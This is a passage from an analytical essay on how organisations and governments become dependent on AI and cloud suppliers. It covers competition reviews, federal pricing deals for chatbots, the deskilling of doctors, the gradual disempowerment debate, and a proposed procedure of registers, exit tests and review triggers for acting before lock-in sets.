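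The contracts also limited what the developers could do elsewhere. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Technical ties added to the difficulty of leaving a partner. Amazon and Google each design AI chips that customers can rent only from them, and a developer that changes chips may have to rewrite the software it built for the old ones.

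OpenAI's history gives a rough idea of how long switching cloud providers takes. In July 2019 it agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes in its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. The EU's Data Act now allows suppliers seven months. OpenAI may not have been in a hurry, so a faster move may have been possible.

The FTC's staff wanted to inform policymakers "now, and not years after the fact", and listed switching costs among the "areas to watch". Two of the five commissioners objected to that section. Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that a quick study of three partnerships could not support conclusions about the industry's future, and that readers should skip the section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". Ferguson became the FTC's chairman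 three days later.

Ferguson was right that the study could not show harm to competition, as the staff themselves had said. But the section also contained facts about contracts and chips that readers would miss if they skipped it. He also wrote that AI might be the biggest challenge yet to the large technology companies, and that the FTC had to make sure those companies did not control AI developers in order to blunt that challenge.

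OpenAI has since become less dependent on any one supplier. Four days after the FTC published the report, Microsoft gave up being OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up that right too in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A week later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. But OpenAI has also promised the largest suppliers more money than ever, and start-ups lack its bargaining power. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed AI chips for short periods.

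Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) began with a call for comments on 8 December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. The formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and closed the next day. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA had by then read large volumes of internal documents, and important terms of the partnership had changed during that review.

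The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it, so the partnership did not qualify for a merger review. The CMA added that its decision was not a finding that "no competition concerns arise", in a statement quoted in National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. British merger law can also cover a company gaining material influence, a smaller step than gaining control, but Microsoft had first invested in 2019, when OpenAI was a little-known laboratory with no commercial product.

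Officials in both countries therefore noticed the ties while they were still forming. British officials lacked the authority to act, as the FCC did with Apple's App Store. The FTC could have challenged the agreements in court, but it had only a description of them and no evidence yet of harm. Neither case is clearly a missed decision point, because the exclusivity that worried people most ended without anyone ordering it.

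### Assistants on phones

AI assistants can now get the kind of default position that made Google's search engine hard to displace. In April 2025, a Google executive testified that the company had started paying Samsung in January to preinstall its Gemini app. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models, including those behind a new version of its Siri assistant, would be based on Gemini models.

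These arrangements create different kinds of dependence. A Samsung owner can ignore Gemini and open another app, although the history of search suggests many won't. An iPhone owner may never learn which company's model is answering, but Apple can replace that model without its customers having to change anything. The work and expense of switching fall on Apple, which has the staff and money to handle them.

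Somebody with authority noticed this route early, since Judge Mehta's order in the search case also covers exclusive contracts for Gemini.

### Almost free for the government

In August 2025 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, signed three AI deals under a programme called OneGov. On 6 August it announced that a whole agency could use OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 a year (GSA, 2025). On 12 August it offered Anthropic's Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and on 21 August it added Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency.

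The government had paid $191 a year for each ChatGPT user, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. An agency with 1,000 users would have saved $190,999. FedScoop reported in the summer of 2026 that officials credited OneGov's cloud and AI deals with saving more than $1 billion, but that the GSA had no public plan for when the AI deals expired.

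The new terms look more like an ordinary purchase. From 1 October 2026, agencies pay for ChatGPT according to how much they use it, at a 50 per cent discount that lasts 27 months, as GSA announced. The current price list from GSA shows how the three deals now differ:

| Product | Price in August 2025 | Current price | Current terms end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50 per cent off, by use | December 2028 |
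| Claude | $1 per agency | 40 per cent off, by use | January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |

State, local, territorial and tribal governments can now also buy ChatGPT and Claude on the discounted terms, so these dates matter to many offices outside the federal government.

A low introductory price lets an agency find out cheaply whether a product is useful, and because several suppliers offered low prices at the same time, agencies could compare their products. Such a price doesn't by itself lock an agency in. Switching chatbots is also much easier than rewriting a program built around Amazon's database, since employees can type the same question into either chatbot. Switching becomes harder when an agency connects a system to its records, builds automated procedures around it or stops hiring people to do the work.

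This is the route that most resembles the government's early purchases of cloud computing. OneGov encouraged quick adoption with low prices, as the "Cloud First" policy had with deadlines. Officials can foresee the possible consequences more easily now because they have fifteen years of experience with cloud contracts.

As agencies move to paying by use, their spending will provide some evidence about dependence. Suppose an agency's ChatGPT use would cost $191,000 a year at full price. It paid $1 last year and will pay $95,500 this year, and the bill will double if the discount ends without a replacement. If the agency barely reduces its use, either the product is worth the money or the agency can't easily do without it. We can't tell which from the bills alone, but records of failed attempts to switch would help.

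### Use at work and in AI laboratories

Gallup's November 2026 report *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 per cent used it daily. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The employee and business figures aren't directly comparable, because a business counts as a user even if only one of its employees uses AI.

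None of these figures measures dependence. Someone who asks a chatbot for help three times a year would hardly miss it, and a daily user may only be saving a few minutes. But a small firm that uses AI in one essential process, such as checking insurance claims, could be unable to operate without it and still appear in the survey as a light user.

Dependence is probably deepest at the companies that make the systems. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2025 that it was already writing 90 per cent of the company's code. The laboratories own the models, so they don't depend on an outside supplier, but they do need enough engineers who understand AI-written code well enough to repair it if the models fail and to notice flaws the models introduce. The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how many such engineers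 remain.

Measuring dependence on AI directly would require turning a system off, and something close to that happened in mid-2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

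The episode shows that a government can interrupt a service in other countries with one order to one company, the kind of control that worried Zittrain. It provides less evidence about lock-in, because Fable 5 had only gone on general sale that June. Few customers had had time to build much around it, and those who had could try an older model or a competitor's. The same order would be much harder to cope with if hospitals or tax offices had been using the model for five years.

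### Doctors and lost skill

People can also become dependent on AI by losing the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors then performed some examinations with AI and some without, depending on the date.

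The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The nineteen experienced doctors who performed them found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). The difference was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. One possible reason for the drop is that the doctors had grown used to the AI's prompts and searched less carefully without them.

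Other explanations are possible, because nobody randomly assigned doctors or patients to the earlier or later period. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The later patients may also have been healthier, which would help explain why doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of the AI-assisted examinations, also below the earlier rate. Lost skill can't easily explain that shortfall if AI helps doctors find growths, as most trials of such systems suggest.

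The study is therefore a reasonable warning about lost skill, based on a short period at four centres. It did not test whether the doctors recovered after a few weeks without AI. That matters a great deal for dependence, because losing a skill that returns within a fortnight makes it only slightly harder to leave a supplier, but a skill that only retired doctors still have could take years to rebuild.

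### The gradual disempowerment argument

So far these routes concern particular suppliers and skills. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that dependence could go much further, until people no longer have meaningful influence over their economies, cultures and governments. Their argument does not require any AI system to seek power or any company to plan the outcome. It has six steps:

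1. Economies, cultures and states mostly serve human needs, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because these systems need human workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers.
3. If AI does more of this work, the systems need people less, and people lose influence over them.
4. Some existing incentives already harm people, and AI could pursue them more effectively.
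5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If all of them drift together, people may become unable to command resources or affect decisions, perhaps permanently.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Kulveit and colleagues point out that every society so far has needed its people, so it is easy to underestimate how much that need protects them. They mainly compare this to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and often give their citizens less attention because they don't rely on taxing them.

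A hypothetical example shows how this could happen without anyone becoming poorer. A government collects 80 units of revenue from workers and 20 from AI companies. If the companies' payments rise to 200 while the workers still pay 80, the workers' share falls from 80 to 29 per cent. Public services may improve, and the workers may be glad of it. But a strike or tax revolt would now put much less of the government's income at risk than the companies' departure would.

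Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing the money would move the problem rather than solve it, because people who live on payments from the state depend on the state to remain generous. They add that competition makes it hard for companies and countries to limit their reliance on AI. A company that insists on human approval of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind in the same way.

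The argument is also a reason to expect that skills will be lost. If people think AI will soon do a job, fewer of them train for it and fewer employers pay for training. The human alternative to AI then disappears before AI is fully ready to replace it, so the job goes to AI as expected.

Each step is plausible, but the conclusion follows only if all of them hold for a long time. Oil wealth does not always weaken democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that existing institutions can survive when a state depends less on its taxpayers. By the paper's figures, the share of American national income that goes to workers had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so the main change the paper predicts had not yet appeared in that measure. But a falling need for human work would be a new kind of pressure, so past stability is limited evidence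 about its effects.

### Conflict and slow institutions

Jedlička objects that such scenarios leave out opposition. He expects people who lose work or independence to organise against AI, and people who depend on AI for their living to defend it. He notes that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. American screenwriters won rules on the use of AI after striking in 2023.

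He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's government controls its companies and public debate more tightly, so he thinks a single worldwide slide is unlikely. He describes a possible "social singularity", in which people's expectation of very powerful AI changes politics enough to redirect the technology before it arrives.

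The prospect of revolt is a good objection to the claim that society would drift quietly, but a weaker reason to think the drift would stop. The machine-breakers did not keep the machines out. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt interrupted them, and that suppressing a revolt could entrench the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues had also considered resistance, and feared that AI-assisted surveillance and policing would make it less effective.

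In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree with the gradual scenario about how fast AI will change society. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but they think the pace of that change will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations adapt. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want to reform such institutions rather than protect them as they are or expect AI to sweep them aside. They also think that society's resilience, its ability to absorb failures and misuse, is the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

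In one experiment, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that leading AI agents had produced on open-ended questions. A repeat with newer models is planned. Even if AI stays weaker at such work than at mathematics and coding, people can come to depend on it, just as airlines depended on CrowdStrike's software although it was not especially intelligent.

If organisations do set the pace, officials have more time to act than the speed of new models suggests. But a hospital that takes ten years to reorganise around AI will probably also take years to reorganise again if the AI becomes too expensive or unreliable. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Societies adapted to both over decades and now can't function without them.

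Despite their disagreement, Kulveit and colleagues and their critics all describe dependence as building up through the separate choices of many organisations, with no single actor having authority over the total. Any decision points will therefore belong to actors with narrower authority, such as an agency that buys software or a regulator that enforces a law.

### Decisions still open

Several identifiable actors have decisions to make over the next few years. Reuters reported the White House deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (3 December 2026), and The Paypers described New York's law in *New York RAISE Act* (November).

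| Date | Actor | What is open | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Whom to hire as outside auditors, and how much power to give new internal safety teams | Safety |
| 1 January 2027 | New York State | How strictly to enforce the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Safety |
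| 31 January 2027 | The White House and the six companies | How demanding the minimum standards for internal controls will be | Safety |
| February 2027 | GSA | What replaces the $0.47 Gemini deal | Dependence |
| June 2027 | Amazon and Microsoft | How to comply with the Digital Markets Act in their cloud businesses | Dependence |
| No date yet | European Commission | Whether to extend rules on connecting rival services to the cloud, and which AI services to investigate | Dependence |
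| December 2028 and January 2029 | GSA | What replaces the ChatGPT and Claude discounts | Dependence |

The American safety measures respond to dangers that many people have noticed, and they could produce useful information. The White House commitments are voluntary, and the EU's experience with voluntary codes for switching between cloud providers is a reason for caution. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, but the law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

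Even strict versions of these measures would mostly fail to address dependence. An auditor may conclude that a model is safe without asking how many hospitals could manage without it. An incident report may describe a failure in detail but omit which customers had no alternative. A safer model may even encourage people to rely on it more, which could be worthwhile if failures become much rarer.

European regulators are looking at dependence more directly, starting with cloud services. *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (The News International, 2026) reports that the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said in December that AI and cloud services were priorities and that "more investigations are on the way". The Digital Markets Act's rules on making rival services work together don't yet apply to cloud computing, and her officials are studying whether extending them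 would help customers use several clouds at once. This could matter for AI because many businesses use AI models through their existing cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer a range of models this way, so a business can switch models fairly easily while becoming more dependent on the cloud that supplies them.

The GSA's decision in February 2027 has attracted much less attention than the safety deadlines, but it is the one most like the cloud purchases of 2010. The agency has the authority to set terms and several suppliers that want its business. It could just renew the low price, or it could also ask Google to let agencies take their instructions, records and automated procedures to another supplier in a usable form. That would be far easier to get now than after several more years of use.

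## Spotting a decision point while it is still open

An official looking for a decision point before it closes has less evidence than a historian, because no court has published the emails yet and nobody knows how the case will end. But the official can create the records that historians usually lack, and can still act on them. European and British regulators already carry out parts of the seven-step procedure below.

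| Step | Who could do it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a register of who depends on what | Each organisation, with a ministry or regulator adding up the totals | A few hours per organisation each year |
| List contract renewals, defaults and standards about to be fixed | Purchasing offices and competition authorities | One person's time, and legal power to see private contracts |
| Run exit tests | The organisation that depends on the supplier | Slower service during the test |
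| Set figures in advance that trigger a review | A regulator or legislature | Collecting the same figures every year |
| Record each choice not to act, with reasons and a date to revisit it | Whoever made the choice | About an hour per decision |
| Preserve dissents | The same body's records office | Little money, some embarrassment |
| Score forecasts | Somebody outside the team that made them | A few days a year |

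### A register of dependence

In the cloud cases, nobody was required to add up how much of the government relied on one supplier. A register fixes that with fairly little work. Each of the forty medical practices could fill in one line per service, giving the supplier, what would stop without it, when the contract ends and when the practice last exported its data. At three hours a year per practice, this would take 120 hours a year across the region.

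The EU has built something similar for finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force since January 2025, covers banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto-asset businesses, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for computing, software and data services. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU's three financial supervisors used these registers to decide which suppliers were critical. Under DORA, they must consider how much disruption a supplier's failure would cause, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for essential work, and how hard the supplier would be to replace.

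The first list, published on 18 November 2025, named 19 companies, as HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* reports. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. EU supervisors can inspect the listed companies and make recommendations to them.

Britain's regime for "critical third parties" has moved more slowly. The Treasury made its first four designations in July 2026, eighteen months after it gained the power and nine months after the Amazon outage that hit Lloyds Bank. The four were Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). In November the Treasury added five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The regulators are still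 deciding how to recover the cost of overseeing these companies, and comments are due by 19 January 2027 (Financial News, 2026, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*).

So far, regulators have mainly used both regimes to identify important suppliers and begin supervising them. The regimes are meant to prevent a sudden failure from spreading through the financial system, which is different from making it easier for a bank to leave a supplier. Better supervision could increase dependence if banks come to see the listed companies as the safe choice. British rules try to limit this by barring designated companies from presenting their status as a regulator's endorsement.

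A register can also miss important suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) argues that some companies left off the EU list could have met the criteria. It points to an outage on the day the list came out, when a fault at Cloudflare, a company that helps deliver and protect websites, made many of them unreachable. Neither Cloudflare nor CrowdStrike was on the list. DORA's registers record some subcontractors, but a bank may not know all the companies its suppliers rely on. This gap could be large with AI. If a bank uses an AI model through Amazon's cloud, a carelessly kept register would show only Amazon, and if employees use a free chatbot, there may be no contract to record.

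### A calendar of dates when terms can change

Some decisions are much easier to change on particular dates, so the next step is to list those dates. Judge Mehta's one-year limit on Google's default deals makes some of them easy to find, because each deal must end or be renewed within a year. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) allows 18 months to investigate whether the Digital Markets Act's duties suit cloud computing, so the Commission's report is due by about May 2027.

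An agency usually has to decide whether to replace a product well before its contract ends. The federal discount on ChatGPT runs until December 2028. If an agency needs nine months to buy a replacement and seven months to move its work, it has to start by August 2027. An agency that puts only the December date on its calendar would be reminded too late to do anything except renew.

This step fails when contracts are secret or renew automatically, or when a standard spreads without a vote. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a shared way to connect AI systems to outside data and tools, and within months OpenAI and Google said they would support it. An open protocol like this can make switching easier, but a standard controlled by one company could spread just as fast, without any meeting for officials to attend.

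### Exit tests

In an *exit test*, an organisation tries running without a supplier, or moving to another, to measure its dependence. DORA already requires financial firms to have and test exit plans for services that support critical or important functions.

The forty practices could each switch off their AI telephone system for one quiet afternoon a year. They would record how many calls went unanswered, how many urgent patients waited too long and how many hours the service took to return to normal. If temporary help cost €200 per practice, this would cost €8,000 in total. In a separate test, one practice would move its data to supplier B and check whether its staff could use it.

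Organisations can easily make these tests too gentle by warning everyone in advance, picking the quietest week of the year or letting the supplier's engineers help. They may also test only on paper, which shows that a plan exists but not that it works. A hospital has good reason to avoid a realistic test that could hurt patients, so it might start with a small group and keep the AI system ready to switch back on.

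Regular practice without AI may not be enough to preserve skills either. Doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study kept performing many examinations without AI, but they found growths in fewer of those patients than before.

Outages can serve as unplanned exit tests. When Anthropic disabled two of its models in mid-2026, each customer could have recorded how long it took to resume normal work and what it used instead. A regulator could collect these records after every large outage at little cost.

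### Early-warning signals from other sciences

Ecologists have looked for general signs that a system is about to change abruptly. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Marten Scheffer and colleagues explained that many systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point.

Suppose a disturbance pushes the amount of algae in a lake 8 units above normal. If half of the excess disappears each week, only 1 unit remains after three weeks. Nearer the tipping point, perhaps only a tenth disappears each week, so 5.8 units remain, and the effects of small shocks accumulate. With the same random weather, the variance of the algae level is then about four times as large, and the correlation between one week's level and the next rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A researcher can look for these changes without disturbing the lake.

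Experimental evidence supports this. In 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported that they had slowly added predatory fish to a lake and detected warning signals more than a year before its food web finished changing.

Markets probably don't give such clear signals. The method assumes a normal state to which the system returns, but a growing market may not have one. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, nothing pulls the lead back towards zero before lock-in. Leads of 5 and 19 are each as likely to grow as to shrink, so there is no slowdown to detect as the lead approaches the threshold of 20. The data are also much sparser, since a sensor can measure a lake every few minutes while officials may get a reliable market-share figure once a year. And a dependence can change abruptly when two executives sign a contract, which earlier trends would not reveal.

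In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that sometimes tipped purely by chance. When they looked only at the systems that had tipped, many seemed to show warning signals beforehand. Someone who searched the histories of Google and Apple for such patterns could be misled in the same way.

Measuring recovery is still useful for a single organisation. If the practices needed two hours to restore normal telephone service in the first year's exit test, two days in the second and two weeks in the third, they would know they were becoming more dependent, without needing any theory of tipping points.

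### Figures that trigger a review

Setting a numerical threshold in advance makes it harder to keep putting off a decision, because somebody has to explain why one that seemed sensible last year no longer matters.

A higher threshold for action means fewer false alarms but more misses. Suppose a group of hospitals plans a review if doctors' detection rate without AI falls by 3 percentage points between two periods. With the numbers of patients in the Polish study, chance alone would produce a fall that large about one time in ten. Raising the threshold to 6 points would cut false alarms to about one in two hundred, but the hospitals would miss a real fall of 4 points about four times in five. A false alarm leads only to a review, so the lower threshold may be better here.

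The Digital Markets Act's thresholds have produced both false alarms and misses. According to European Commission staff, companies that met the thresholds had filed 15 arguments against designation by April 2026. The Commission accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated the other five in more depth. No major cloud provider reported meeting the thresholds in 2023, and many respondents to a consultation blamed the definitions of "business users" and "end users". The Commission later corrected this by designating Amazon and Microsoft anyway.

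The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) also lets the Commission designate a company that is not yet entrenched but will foreseeably gain an entrenched and durable position in the near future. The Commission can then impose only some of the usual duties, and only those needed to stop the company from gaining that position unfairly. The available duties include not making it unreasonably hard to end a contract and letting users take their data elsewhere, which is much like the exportable records that a health authority could have required from supplier A.

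The Commission has never used this provision, although its staff wrote in April 2026 that they consider it when they look for possible new gatekeepers. The Commission came closest in April 2024, when it designated Apple's iPad software. LexBlog's *When the rubber hits the digital road* (2025) explains that the software had too few users to meet the threshold but that the Commission expected the number to rise soon. Because the Commission found that Apple's position was already entrenched, it had to forecast only the number of users. Nobody yet knows how much evidence a court would require for a forecast of entrenchment.

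### Recording decisions not to act

Historians can reconstruct the DoubleClick decision fairly well because Harbour published her dissent. The 2013 decision on Google's phone contracts is harder, since the public had to wait for leaks to learn what the FTC's staff had advised. A short entry written at the time would have helped the commissioners as well as historians. It might have read:

- **Decision:** take no action on exclusive default contracts for phones.
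- **Main reason:** changing a default is easy, and mobile searches are a small part of the market.
- **Disagreement:** the lawyers put mobile at 17.3 per cent of Google's searches and the economists at 8 per cent.
- **To find out:** which figure is right, and how much Google pays for defaults.
- **Revisit:** January 2014, or earlier if mobile passes 25 per cent.

Writing this would have taken about an hour and would not have committed the FTC to anything. It would also have made the two staffs' disagreement about a fact they could check harder to overlook. Britain's CMA did part of this when it set a six-month review of Amazon's and Microsoft's voluntary steps.

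The entry could also include forecasts to score later. Suppose the lawyers had given an 80 per cent chance that most American Google searches would come from mobile devices by the end of 2015, and the economists had given 20 per cent. Google announced in May 2015 that this had happened. The lawyers' Brier score would have been 0.04 and the economists' 0.64, where lower is better. One forecast proves little about either staff, and the lawyers were wrong about the growth of online advertising. But after twenty or thirty forecasts, the FTC would have had some idea whose judgement to trust on which subjects.

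Such records can become useless if officials expect them to be read aloud in court. They may write vague reasons, leave out doubts or hold the real discussion by telephone. Keeping the entries confidential for a fixed period would help, but the FTC can protect staff memos for 25 years, which is too long for anyone to learn from them in time for the next case. Five years might be a reasonable compromise. The date to revisit a decision can also pass unnoticed, so someone other than whoever made it should be responsible for reopening it.

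### Testing three triggers on past cases

The eight warnings counted earlier can be used to try out some triggers. Switching rates would be ideal, but hardly anyone published them at the time. These three need only information that an official could have had:

1. **Size:** the supplier is at least twice as large as its nearest rival.
2. **Duration:** it has been the largest for at least three years, as long as the Digital Markets Act's test.
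3. **Blocking:** its contracts or technical rules keep rivals from reaching its users.

A review starts when at least two of them are met. Each case has a stated year, and later figures don't count.

| Case and year | Size | Duration | Blocking | Review? | Entrenched ten years later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T's telephone equipment, 1956 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Windows, 1998 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
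| Google's search engine, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apple's App Store, February 2011 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon's cloud, August 2013 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Telephone companies in computing, 1966 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| AOL's instant messaging, January 2001 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| MySpace, January 2007 | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The size figure for Apple is the IHS estimate that its store took 83 per cent of the money spent in mobile app stores. The figure for Amazon comes from the research firm Gartner, which reported in August 2013 that Amazon had more than five times as much computing capacity in use as 14 competitors combined. In 2012, the FTC could see the terms of Google's phone contracts, but the public could not.

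The triggers produce five hits, no misses and one false alarm. This is weak evidence for them, because whoever chose them already knew the outcomes. If the duration test were two years instead of three, MySpace would also be reviewed, making two false alarms. If a review required all three triggers, Apple and Amazon would not be reviewed.

Chance could also produce this result. A rule that picked six of the eight cases at random would include all five entrenched ones about 11 per cent of the time. Somebody who tried ten such unrelated rules would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one that included all five.

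Some of the hits would also have come too late. AT&T and Windows were already entrenched in the stated years, so officials would have learned nothing new from a review. In Apple's case, however, IHS published its estimate in the same month Apple announced its subscription terms, when the American agencies were considering only those terms. A review based on Apple's overall position could have continued after Apple dropped its price rule in June.

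The triggers don't fit the case of the telephone companies well. Only one of the three had been met when the FCC opened its computer inquiry in 1966, yet that inquiry is one of the better examples of early action. If the FCC had needed two, it would have had to wait. Triggers should therefore require officials to look, but officials should be free to look earlier.

A fairer test would use cases that weren't used to choose the triggers. Officials could write the triggers down now, apply them to fifty current products and count the results in 2036.

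### Applying them to AI in the US government

The chatbots that federal agencies buy through the OneGov programme would not cause a review. It is unclear whether the size trigger is met, because the government's price list doesn't show how much agencies use each product. The duration trigger isn't met, because the deals began only in August 2025. The blocking trigger isn't met either, because agencies can buy from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

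This is a reasonable result for dependence on any one supplier. But the triggers cannot detect dependence on AI in general, because all three come from cases in which one company gained control. For example, three suppliers could compete hard for an agency's business while the agency stopped hiring people who can do the work without AI.

Checking when the contract ends and running an exit test would be more useful here. Google's $0.47 deal ends in February 2027. Before then, one agency could ask 50 employees to spend a week using a competing product and another week using no chatbot. If each person lost two hours a day in both weeks, at $60 an hour, the test would cost $60,000. That seems more sensible when compared with the $191,000 a year that ChatGPT used to cost an agency with 1,000 users. Few agencies would think of running the test, probably because $60,000 seems absurd for a product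 that costs less than a dollar.

Before the test, the agency could set its own triggers for a review. For example, it might start one if employees cannot move their saved instructions and automated procedures to another supplier within 30 days, or if fewer than half of the people responsible for an essential task have done it without AI in the past year. Both numbers are guesses, but writing them down before seeing the results would at least prevent the agency from choosing thresholds it already knows it passed.

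### Will companies game the measures?

Companies can probably game these rules. A company might split a service in two so that neither half has enough users to meet a threshold. The Digital Markets Act bans this, but companies can also dispute what counts as a user. Suppliers might publish an export format that technically meets a rule, as with supplier A's printed pages. Organisations can also game their own exit tests, because a manager may not want to report that a department failed.

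Officials can make gaming harder by choosing the date of a test at short notice and by keeping the right to investigate companies below the threshold, as the Commission did with cloud services. This makes the system less predictable, and companies have a fair interest in knowing which rules apply to them. The unpredictability is a small problem when the consequence is a review and a larger one when the consequence is binding duties.

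### Do reviews protect the companies they examine?

Compliance can be a fixed cost, which is harder on small companies. A €2 million review takes 10 per cent of a company's revenue if that revenue is €20 million, but only 0.002 per cent if it is €100 billion. Banks may also prefer suppliers that regulators already supervise.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) raises a related objection to rules for AI, arguing that there is competition and new entry at every level of the industry, that start-ups took an early lead in generative AI, and that broad rules could favour some kinds of AI over others. Its founder, Geoffrey Manne, co-wrote the defence of the FTC's 2013 decision on Google. ITPro reports a similar objection from Amazon to its own designation in *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*.

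These objections are stronger against detailed duties than against the procedure described here. Customers keep the register and run the exit tests, so a new supplier would have little to fill in. A customer that has practised leaving may also be more willing to try a small supplier, because it can leave if the supplier fails. The objections would become much stronger if regulators asked every start-up to file the same reports as Amazon.

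### Is AI moving too fast for this?

The Digital Markets Act's thresholds are slow to take effect. If an AI service first passed 45 million monthly European users in 2026 and met the other tests as well, it would have to stay above the thresholds in 2027 and 2028 before the law presumed it was a gatekeeper. The company would then have two months to report this, the Commission 45 working days to decide, and the company six months to comply, so its duties would begin around November 2029.

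Using the provision on expected entrenchment could be faster. The Commission took nearly 13 months to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. If it opened an investigation of an AI company in January 2027 and worked at the same pace, the duties would begin around August 2028. That is still slow for AI, but it would save more than a year.

The Digital Markets Act may not cover the right products, however. Göhsl (2025), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, thinks it is "by no means certain" that the law applies to AI agents, because their business models differ from those of existing platforms. The Commission is considering whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, which the law already lists. Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, reports that the Commission's 2026 review left the law's scope unchanged. The Open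 Markets Institute criticised that choice and wants regular updates for new technologies. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* also says that such laws may date quickly, although ICLE's researchers are generally much more sceptical of early rules.

The procedure's other steps can take less time than legislation. An agency can run an exit test this month, and it can tie its next review to an event, such as connecting a chatbot to its records, instead of an annual date.

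### What if nobody has the power to act?

This is the hardest objection, because even a perfect register would not have let the FCC regulate Apple. Adan and colleagues found a similar problem in the twelve African AI testing projects they studied. People who designed an evaluation but did not control the computers, data or funding behind it were never more than partly independent. An office that keeps a register but relies on suppliers to volunteer their figures would be in much the same position.

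The register can still help if each entry names the body that could act. Where no such body exists, the entry should say so, and the office should send it to the legislature with a deadline for a reply. After Apple's reply about Google Voice in August 2009, the FCC could have written to Congress that no agency had clear authority over who decides what people install on their phones. Congress might well have ignored the letter, but it would have been told about the gap thirteen years before the Senate failed to vote on its app-store bill.
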